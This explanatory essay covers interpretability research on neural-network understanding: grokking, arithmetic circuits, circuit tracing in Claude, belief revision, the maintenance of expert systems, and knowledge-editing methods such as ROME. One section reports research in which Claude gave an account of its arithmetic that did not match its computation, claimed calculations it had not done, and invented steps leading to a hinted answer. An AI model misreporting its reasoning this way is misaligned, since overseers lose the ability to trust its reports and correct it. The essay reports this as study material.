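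Their main objection is that probes are too coarse to identify a mental state such as belief. People can accept something for a practical purpose without believing it. An engineer may design a bridge as if it would carry its maximum load every day, while knowing that it won't. Belief and acceptance can have the same content, and both can guide action and fit with a person's other commitments, so a probe for truth could respond to either. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes, which may affect what someone accepts. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must combine internal evidence with tests of behaviour in many contexts, much as neuroscientists need to study behaviour to understand a brain.

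This objection is more serious for claims about what a chatbot believes than for the claim that Othello-GPT tracks a board. Othello-GPT has only one task, and the researchers did observe its behaviour after each intervention. A chatbot may use the same internal state differently in a quiz, a travel plan and a piece of fiction. To find out whether it believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, researchers would have to change that state in all three settings, vary the evidence and the stakes, and check whether its responses changed as they would if it held that belief.

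## Do networks learn general rules or many separate shortcuts?

Othello-GPT seemed to use both its internal board and simpler shortcuts. Arithmetic is a good subject for studying such mixtures because the correct rule is known. A network that adds correctly may have memorised the sums, learned one rule that covers them all, or learned many shortcuts that each cover some of them. Researchers can look inside the network to find out which it did.

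### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This is ordinary addition, except that the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7 (120 − 113). They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such a delayed jump in 2022, after one of them went on holiday and left a network training. The jump is known as grokking, after a word for deep understanding in Robert Heinlein's science fiction.

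The network changed gradually, although the jump in accuracy looks like a sudden insight. Once the researchers knew the network's final method, they could measure how much it relied on that method at each stage. It memorised answers for roughly the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the general method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers acted as noise that hampered the general method, so accuracy jumped only when the network shed them.

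The network shed its memorised answers because of weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The general method needs smaller weights overall than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. Given enough training examples, they improved on seen and unseen pairs at the same time. Whether a network ends up with a rule or a table therefore depends on its training as well as on the task.

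### Addition on a circle

The method that the network learned treats numbers as angles. A 12-hour clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

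For 8 + 7, these give

cos(A + B) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(A + B) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1.

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is the right answer. Going round the circle has the same effect as subtracting 12, so no step needs to subtract it.

To turn the angle back into a number, the network then gives each possible answer the score cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The right answer scores 1. On the clock, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, but with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score more than 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably from the right answer.

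The network solves this problem by using several circles at once. On circle k, moving from one number to the next turns the angle by k × 360/113 degrees. The main network used circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Circle | Right answer | Answer off by 1 | Answer off by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
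| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

An answer that is off by 8 does almost as well as the right one on circles 14 and 42, but circles 35 and 52 rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues found this method by examining the trained weights and checked it in several ways. The vectors for the 113 numbers had a repeating pattern with only six significant frequencies, and the later layers used five of these. The formulas explained 93–98% of the variation along the directions where the MLP layer should carry the cosine and sine of the sum. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP units with values calculated from sines and cosines, the network's accuracy did not change.

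The strongest evidence came from removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, but removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. If the network had also relied on some other method, the second removal should have increased the loss.

Beckmann and Queloz treat such a circuit as a case of principled understanding, the highest of their three tiers. It also does well on Freeborn's test of compression, since five circles replace a table of 12,769 sums. Most people would instead add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. They could also apply addition to apples or money, which this network has never encountered.

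### Other small networks

The circular method appears in more than one network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

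Multiplication at first seemed messier. Networks learned it, but their activations contained every frequency instead of a few, so researchers suspected a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the wrong mathematical tool. With a tool suited to multiplication, the pattern is simple, because the network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³, then add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. An apparent jumble inside a network may therefore be a rule that researchers haven't recognised.

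### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of these models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model affected its answer, the researchers replaced one part's activations with those from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the answer changed.

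When Llama 3 8B solved arithmetic problems, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. Good results required only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of these layers. Many responded to a simple numerical pattern. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made the answers in that range more probable. Another might respond when the first number is even. The combined effects of these units give 158 the most support as the answer to 226 − 68, although no single unit identifies it.

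Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they describe as neither a general algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums. They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one type of heuristic. When they switched off all the units for one type, accuracy on the sums that should use that heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Switching off units from several heuristics relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more.

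The bag of heuristics also fails differently from a general rule. Sums that the model got wrong had, if anything, more relevant heuristic units than those it got right, but these units gave the correct answer slightly less total support. There was also no sign of grokking. In Pythia, a model whose training records are public, the heuristics accumulated gradually and were the main source of correct answers from the earliest stage studied.

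One weakness of the heuristics study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people chose the types of heuristic. Another is that a unit that responds to even numbers can be described either as following a shortcut about even numbers or as marking a position on a circle of period 2. Later work makes the second description more plausible. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports a study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the models in the heuristics study. It found that 28 units in one layer do the addition for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Asked which month is eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February.

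So the same family of models appears to contain a general method for addition. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted that such circular patterns exist, but they regard them as only part of the mechanism. A unit that responds only to results between 150 and 180 is hard to explain with a small circular pattern. Their study also covered all four arithmetic operations, and nobody has shown that one compact circuit performs all four.

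### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where two shortcuts combine into something close to a rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path produced a rough estimate, near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised association between 6 + 9 and a final 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

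Neither path could give that answer alone. Together they work whenever the estimate is off by less than five, because only one number in that range has the right last digit. Each path is therefore a shortcut, but that does not make the whole calculation unreliable.

The model also uses the last-digit path outside explicit addition problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

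The researchers traced the sum with the simplified replacement components mentioned in the previous section, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so Claude may have used other paths too.

### What Claude said it did

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the tracing showed no sign that Claude had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them because human writing doesn't show how to produce a sum in a single step.

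The explanation correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, so Claude does know the school method in some sense. But the explanation isn't evidence of how Claude reached the answer. Someone who wants to correct a model and asks it how it works may therefore look for the wrong mechanism.

The steps a model writes before its answer can be more informative than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the model can use them as it continues, but they aren't always accurate. When Claude was asked for a square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. If the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to it.

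### Polyphonic understanding

Queloz and Beckmann see good and crude mechanisms working in parallel in language models. They call this mix "polyphony" and base an account of understanding on it. They compare a model to a jury with new members every day. Each day's jurors read some of the notes left on a table and add their own. Nobody is in charge or sees the whole case, but the jury still delivers one verdict. The table stands for the vectors that pass through a transformer, and each day's jurors stand for one layer.

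Polyphony can mean either that several paths each supply part of an answer, like the two in Claude's sum, or that a network has several circuits, each sufficient for the same task. Xi Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 20 times and found multiple circuits with little overlap that could each sustain its performance on a task. Three connections seemed to be shared, but the network could still perform the task without any one of them.

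Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if "sound circuitry" produces its output. Sound circuitry consists of internal states that track the relevant structure of the subject, and steps that use this structure to get reliable results. In the given case, the model has to activate this circuitry and apply it correctly, and less reliable mechanisms must not outweigh it. The understanding is deeper when the circuitry is more accurate and general. The circuitry's "hold" is how consistently it controls what the model does.

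A model that lacks a good method can make the same mistakes as one that has a good method but doesn't use it reliably. Daking Rai and colleagues studied language models that made mistakes when balancing parentheses. Strengthening the models' reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had a good method, but worse ones were interfering with it. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that something similar may explain how GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and recognise bad rhymes but still write them.

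Defenders of Queloz and Beckmann's account could excuse any failure by saying that the network has the right circuitry but that this circuitry has too little influence on its output. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that researchers can test this claim by examining the network's internals, as Rai and colleagues did. But researchers have done this for only a few tasks, mostly in small or older models.

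Like Freeborn's account, this one doesn't exclude conventional programs. A pocket calculator always uses its reliable circuitry for addition, so it would seem to understand addition perfectly. That may be acceptable for deciding when to trust an answer, which is the purpose Queloz and Beckmann give. But the account is less helpful for deciding whether a network understands more than a conventional program does.

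### Is this different from people?

People also mix rules and shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, many would add 60 to 36 and take away 1, and almost all would rely on sums they had memorised as children. Brains also have backup routes, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Queloz and Beckmann accept this and cite research in which people felt sure they understood a familiar mechanism, then found large gaps in their understanding when they tried to explain it.

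They argue that the difference is in how well the parts work together. Someone who can explain how to add can usually also do it, and normally follows the principles they explain when calculating. People achieve this partly with external aids. For example, someone who half remembers Kepler's laws can use pen and paper to test the fragments against each other and revise them until they fit.

Models that write out their reasoning may be closer than other models to people in how reliably they coordinate their abilities. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model's written steps consist of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that a model without reasoning training could already make them. They closed most of the performance gap between the two models by using a simple classifier to choose the next move and adjusting the second model's activations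 to match. Queloz and Beckmann still think that current models coordinate their abilities less reliably than people do.

Freeborn reaches a similar view of neural networks in general. He calls their understanding "fractured" because it often consists of fragments that are each reliable in a limited area, with few principles unifying them. Queloz and Beckmann object that the word suggests a loss of unity, even though having several routes to an answer can make a system more accurate and robust.

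The comparison with people is uneven because researchers know about human methods of calculation mostly from behaviour and people's own accounts. Relying on Claude's account of its sum would have misled them. The evidence supports a difference between people and Claude in how closely calculating and explaining are connected, but it doesn't show that human calculation follows a single procedure.

### Several routes to one answer

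If a network has learned a general rule, it is hard to edit one answer without changing others, whereas if it has learned many separate shortcuts, correcting one can leave the rest unchanged. Suppose developers wanted the network that adds modulo 113 to answer 8 to 3 + 4 without changing its other answers. All its answers come from the same five circles, so adjusting a circle would change other sums. The developers would have to add a memorised exception.

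If a network reaches an answer by several routes, editing one of them may change too little. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one route goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and developers changed only the link between Texas and Austin, the direct route would still favour Austin.

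An edit can override the old route. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento" even though the direct route was still there. But the researchers only changed activations temporarily, and they could make the change as strong as they liked. Other routes can be harder to override. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads complete a sentence by copying a name from earlier in it. If researchers suppress one of these heads, others in later layers partly take over, which is known as the hydra effect.

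Finding a circuit that produces an answer therefore doesn't show that changing the circuit will remove the answer everywhere. Some edited models give the new answer to the question that developers targeted but the old answer to a different question, which may activate another route.

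## How is knowledge changed in a conventional program?

A conventional program can also give an old answer if it stores the same fact in two places and someone updates only one of them. Programmers try to avoid this by storing each fact once and having every other part of the program look it up there.

A fair comparison holds a program and a network to the same standards. After a change, the system should give the new answer however the user words the question. It should leave unrelated answers alone, which researchers who edit networks call locality. It should also change whatever follows from the new fact, which they call ripple effects. Finally, an engineer should be able to undo the change. The comparison should use real programs, including their bugs and the maintenance they need.

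### A database of siblings

A small logic database can meet all four demands. This one lists one parent for each child, to keep the example short:

| Child | Parent |
|---|---|
| Anna | Ruth |
| Ben | Ruth |
| Carl | Ruth |
| Dora | Maria |

It also contains a rule:

sibling(x, y) if parent(z, x) and parent(z, y) and x ≠ y.

Two different people are siblings if they have the same parent. The program finds siblings by applying this rule to the table whenever a user asks, so nobody has to type them in.

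Suppose the administrator learns that Ben's parent is really Maria and overwrites that one cell. The answers change as follows:

| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | Siblings | Not siblings |
| Ben and Carl | Siblings | Not siblings |
| Ben and Dora | Not siblings | Siblings |
| Anna and Carl | Siblings | Siblings |
| Anna and Dora | Not siblings | Not siblings |
| Carl and Dora | Not siblings | Not siblings |

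The administrator can be sure of this without querying the program. The rule uses only two people's rows to determine whether they are siblings. Whether Anna, Carl and Dora are siblings of one another doesn't depend on Ben's row, so those answers can't change. The program works out answers about Ben from his current row each time, so they can't be out of date. If a second rule counts anyone without siblings as an only child, Dora stops being one, although nobody edited her row.

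RippleEdits, a test of edited language models described in the section after next, includes the same kind of case. Few people would say that the database understands families. A later section considers whether consistent updating is a sign of understanding.

### Modules, tests and version history

The administrator could find Ben's row because people can read the table. Readability isn't enough in a program with a million lines, because nobody can read all of it before each change. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to limit how much programmers have to read. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he argues that dividing a program into modules can make it more flexible and easier to understand, but that the benefit depends on how programmers divide it.

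Parnas recommends listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules. He considers it almost always wrong to start from a flow chart and make each step a module. In the family database, one decision likely to change is how to store the parents. If a single module handles the table and the sibling rule gets a person's parent only through that module, programmers can replace the names in the table with identity numbers without changing the rule. If other parts of the program read the table directly, programmers would have to find and change each one.

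Programmers also write tests, which are small pieces of code that compare the program's answers with the right ones. One test might check that the program identifies Anna and Carl as siblings. Programmers rerun the tests after each change. If one fails, they can check the version history, which lists what changed, when and by whom, then reverse the faulty change and keep the others.

### Conclusions that lose their reasons

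Many programs store their conclusions because repeating a long chain of reasoning is slow. A stored conclusion can remain after the reasons for it no longer hold. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed truth maintenance systems to prevent this. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records a justification with each conclusion, which is the set of statements it derived the conclusion from. The justification for "Anna and Ben are siblings" is their two parent records and the sibling rule.

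When Ben's record changes, such a system takes these steps:

1. It stops treating "Ruth is Ben's parent" as true.
2. It finds the conclusions with that statement in their justifications, which are that Ben is Anna's sibling and Carl's.
3. It withdraws each of these conclusions unless it has another justification.
4. It does the same for anything that depended on the withdrawn conclusions.

Suppose a school sends Anna and Ben a joint newsletter if they are siblings or live at the same address. If someone deletes the fact that they are siblings, they will still get a joint newsletter as long as they live together, because the shared address also justifies it.

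The system also has to avoid circular support. "Ben is Anna's sibling" and "Anna is Ben's sibling" each follow from the other, so each could support the other even after the parent record is deleted. The system therefore keeps a conclusion only if its support leads back to something that doesn't depend on that conclusion.

The same records can help a programmer trace a fault, because they show exactly which assumptions support a conclusion. If the program reaches a contradiction, it can go straight to the assumptions responsible instead of undoing its most recent choices one by one. The records also accurately describe how the program reached its answer, unlike Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

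### What a rational change requires

Recorded justifications don't settle what to give up when a new statement conflicts with several old ones. Logicians and philosophers study this problem in the theory of belief revision. Its dominant model, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from its members. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes the belief p. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences. To revise K by p, one first removes the denial of p and then adds p:

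K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The revised set has to meet six basic requirements:

- Success: it contains p.
- Consistency: it contains no contradiction, unless p is itself contradictory.
- Closure: it contains everything that follows from its members.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing that doesn't follow from K and p together.
- Vacuity: if p doesn't conflict with K, nothing is lost.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent statements produce the same revision.

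Success corresponds to the requirement that an edited system give the new answer, and closure corresponds to the requirement that the edit have ripple effects. Locality corresponds to the model's general principle of giving up as few beliefs as possible.

The requirements often allow more than one result. Suppose K includes the beliefs that Ruth is Ben's parent and that every child has exactly one recorded parent. Anyone who adds that Maria is Ben's parent has to give up one of these beliefs, and the six requirements don't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", or how useful they are in inquiry. This ranking generally favours keeping a general law over a single fact, so the belief about Ruth would be dropped. The administrator made the same choice by overwriting Ben's row instead of adding another.

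Two people with the same beliefs can also respond differently to the same news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob holds the second only because he thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

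Later theories represent this difference with a belief base, a smaller set of basic beliefs from which the others follow. A derived belief disappears when it loses its support, as in a truth maintenance system. Similarly, a database with a list of siblings typed in by hand gives the same answers as one with the sibling rule until someone changes a parent. So a system's current answers do not reliably predict how it will respond to an edit.

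Philosophers dispute some of the AGM requirements. The most debated is recovery, a requirement on contraction under which someone who gives up a belief and then regains it should also regain everything lost with it. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If the reader later learns from a reliable source that she had a child, they shouldn't go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter. Models that use belief bases don't require recovery.

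Success is controversial too, because a sensible person rejects some claims outright. That objection matters less for editing, where the person making the change has already decided that the system should accept the new claim. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, but the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what someone is committed to believing. On that interpretation, the model is a standard for judging a change of mind and doesn't describe how people reason.

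### Consequences nobody wrote down

The family database updates only the conclusions that someone has written a rule for. Without a rule for cousins, it can't list Ben's cousins, even if the records contain enough information to identify them. If someone had typed the number of siblings into a separate column, Anna's entry would still be 2 after the change, when it should be 1.

If an administrator changed Australia's capital to Sydney in the table of capitals, the program would not conclude that parliament now sat there unless it had a rule linking a country's capital to the seat of its parliament. More rules would let it draw more conclusions, but people would have to write them and keep them consistent with one another.

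### The upkeep of XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, learned how much work this could involve. Its customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused delays. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, DEC had tried many times to automate the job before John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie-Mellon University developed an expert system for it in 1979.

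The system was first called R1 and later XCON. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how it made any changes an order needed to be complete and consistent, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC used it regularly from January 1980.

XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it. Most of the DEC engineers who were to maintain it had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language it used. They needed about a year and much help from the university to take over, and by then XCON had about 1,000 rules. It had 2,500 when Polit, who worked at DEC, described the project in 1984. He thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train enough people to maintain XCON, DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

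*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. According to Wright (1993), the system's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules up to date, consistent and valid.

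Any system, including a neural network, would have required some of this effort, since DEC estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge in XCON changed each year. But a large set of rules is also harder to understand than any single rule. For example, a rule that puts a disk drive in the first free slot changes which slots are free for every rule that acts later. A maintainer can read that rule in seconds and still not foresee all its effects. Even so, XCON's maintainers could read whatever they were changing, and they revised thousands of rules a year while the system stayed in use.

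### Repairs that cause new faults

Changes to ordinary software often break something that used to work, a failure that programmers call a regression. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect. In very complex and poorly structured programs, the figure has exceeded 20%. If each repair carried the same independent risk, ten repairs would have a 52% chance of introducing at least one new defect at the 7% rate, and an 89% chance at 20%.

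Incorrect repairs occur in mature programs too. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues) examined them in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. Code that is no longer needed can also cause damage. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

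Jones's rates are for defect repairs, most of which change code. Correcting the entry for Ben's parent changes only a record, so it should be much less risky. It is therefore fairest to compare teaching a network one new fact with changing a record, and changing its general behavior with repairing code, which by Jones's estimate goes wrong about one time in 14.

### When a system learns its behaviour

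Sculley and colleagues at Google argue that learned systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and several more. In a conventional program, programmers can change one module without affecting the others because they can specify what each module should do. Engineers use machine learning exactly when they can't express the desired behaviour as rules without relying on data, so they can't divide a learned system into modules as clearly.

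The paper sums up the result as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a bank uses income, age and postcode to train a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. If the bank removes the postcode and retrains the model, the weights for income and age will probably change too, because the model now uses them to replace some of the missing information. Adding an input, choosing different training examples or altering a training setting can have similar effects.

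If engineers leave a model alone and train a second one to correct its output, the second learns to compensate for the first's particular errors, so improving the first can make the combination worse. Other programs may also depend on a model's output without its developers knowing. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found comparable tools for data dependencies far less common.

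They argue that retraining a model may change other weights, not that it must change all of them, so their slogan is too strong. Their argument also leaves open whether someone could alter a few chosen weights in a large language model without changing the rest of its behaviour.

Some of the programmer's methods still work for networks. Developers can rerun a set of test questions after each change, although the results are little evidence of how the network handles other questions. They can also save a network's weights as a file and reload it to restore an earlier version. This is important because training again on the same data may not produce the same network, as training involves random choices and parallel computation adds further variation. For learned components that other systems use, such as a mapping from words to topics, Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy in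 use until engineers have checked its replacement. The copy may go out of date, however, and maintaining several versions takes more work.

Reversing one change while keeping later ones is much harder in a neural network than in a conventional program. In a program's version history, the correction to Ben's parent might be a single line, which a programmer can undo separately. After further training, comparing a network's old and new weights shows a vast number of small differences, with no indication of which facts they affect. Developers can load the old file, but they lose everything the network has learned since.

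## How can a single fact be changed inside a network?

Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a chosen fact in a trained network without changing the rest of its behaviour. The obvious method is to fine-tune the network on a sentence that states the new fact, but Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that training on a single example tends to overfit. The network may repeat the new sentence but give the old answer to a reworded question, and its answers to unrelated questions may change too.

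The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is one of the locate-then-edit methods, which find the layers that recall a fact and rewrite their weights. Suppose developers want a model to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. Researchers often use false facts like this one because a model can't have learned them already.

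### Causal tracing

To find where a model recalls the tower's location, Meng and colleagues run it on the same sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes improbable.
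3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The model then completes its calculation.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one clean vector recovers much of the lost probability, that vector carries information the model uses to answer.

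The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors had large effects in two places. One was the last layers at the end of the sentence, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 points on average. Most of this came from the MLP layers, whose contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

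Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts as the first section described, and that it does so in the middle MLP layers at the end of the name. But tracing only shows which activations carry the information. To test whether the weights of these layers store the fact, the researchers had to change those weights.

### Keys and values

An MLP layer computes W₂ · σ(W₁ · x), as described in the first section. ROME leaves W₁ unchanged and treats the rest of the layer as a key-value store. The key, k, is the vector σ(W₁ · x). The matrix W₂, which this section calls W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. Unlike in a database, all the entries share one matrix, and every key retrieves something, even a key the network has never computed before. This idea does not require a transformer, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024)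 applies ROME to Mamba, which has a different design.

The researchers get the key for the Space Needle by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the tower's name and averaging the keys at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name, and the words after it can't affect the key because these models process text from left to right. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in" therefore use nearly the same key, so the same value has to supply what the layer contributes to both answers.

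The researchers then search for a new value. They keep every weight fixed and treat the layer's output at the last token of the name as an adjustable vector z. Gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains weights, adjusts z to minimise

−log P(Paris | z) + D(z).

The first term is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability after the prompt. The second measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so keeping it small helps preserve the model's predictions about what kind of thing the tower is. The z that minimizes the sum of the two terms becomes the new value, v.

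The search finds a list of numbers that makes the later layers produce the word "Paris", and researchers don't know what else those numbers represent in the network. In a database, an editor would write the word itself.

### The update

ROME now changes the matrix so that the tower's key retrieves the new value:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The symbols mean:

- W is the old matrix and W′ the new one.
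- k is the tower's key, Wk its old value and v its new value, so v − Wk is the change that the edit has to make.
- C records which keys are common. It is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The top of the fraction is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix of rank one. This is where the method gets its name. The bottom is a single number. When W′ multiplies k, the row times k cancels the bottom, which leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the key k now retrieves exactly the new value.

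Every other key also passes through the new matrix. For another key q,

W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The number s is the share of the change that q receives. ROME's formula finds the matrix that gives k its new value while disturbing the values of the sampled keys as little as possible, but it can't make s zero for every q.

### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0) and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, be (0.6, 0.8). In each value, the first number measures support for "Seattle" and the second measures support for "Paris". If the rows of W are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), both keys retrieve (1, 0), so the model puts both places in Seattle.

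The new value for the tower is (0, 1), so the required change is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Let C be the identity matrix, meaning no direction is more common than another, so C⁻¹k equals k. The update adds −1 and 1 to the two entries in the first column of W, so the new rows are (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

The tower's key now retrieves (0, 1), as intended. The market's key retrieves

(0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = (0.4, 0.6).

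It has received 60% of the change, because s = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. That is enough to move the market to Paris as well.

A realistic C reduces this spillover. Suppose the text sample contains many keys like the market's, so that C is the identity plus 9qqᵀ. Then C⁻¹k is (0.676, −0.432). This is almost at right angles to the market's key, so the market's share falls to about 9%.

### Projecting the change away

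*AlphaEdit*, a method developed by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), goes further and is designed to give protected keys no share. It uses a projection matrix P that removes any part of a vector that lies along the protected keys. In the example, P has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and Pk is (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8).

Putting Pk in place of C⁻¹k in the update gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75). The results compare as follows:

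| Method | Tower's value | Market's value | Market's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | – |
| ROME, C the identity | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 60% |
| ROME, market common in the sample | 0, 1 | 0.91, 0.09 | 9% |
| Projection | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0% |

Protecting one key can increase the unwanted change to another. A third key at (0.6, −0.8) would receive 60% of the change under ROME when C is the identity, but it receives 120% after the projection. In two dimensions, protecting a second key that points in a different direction would make the edit impossible.

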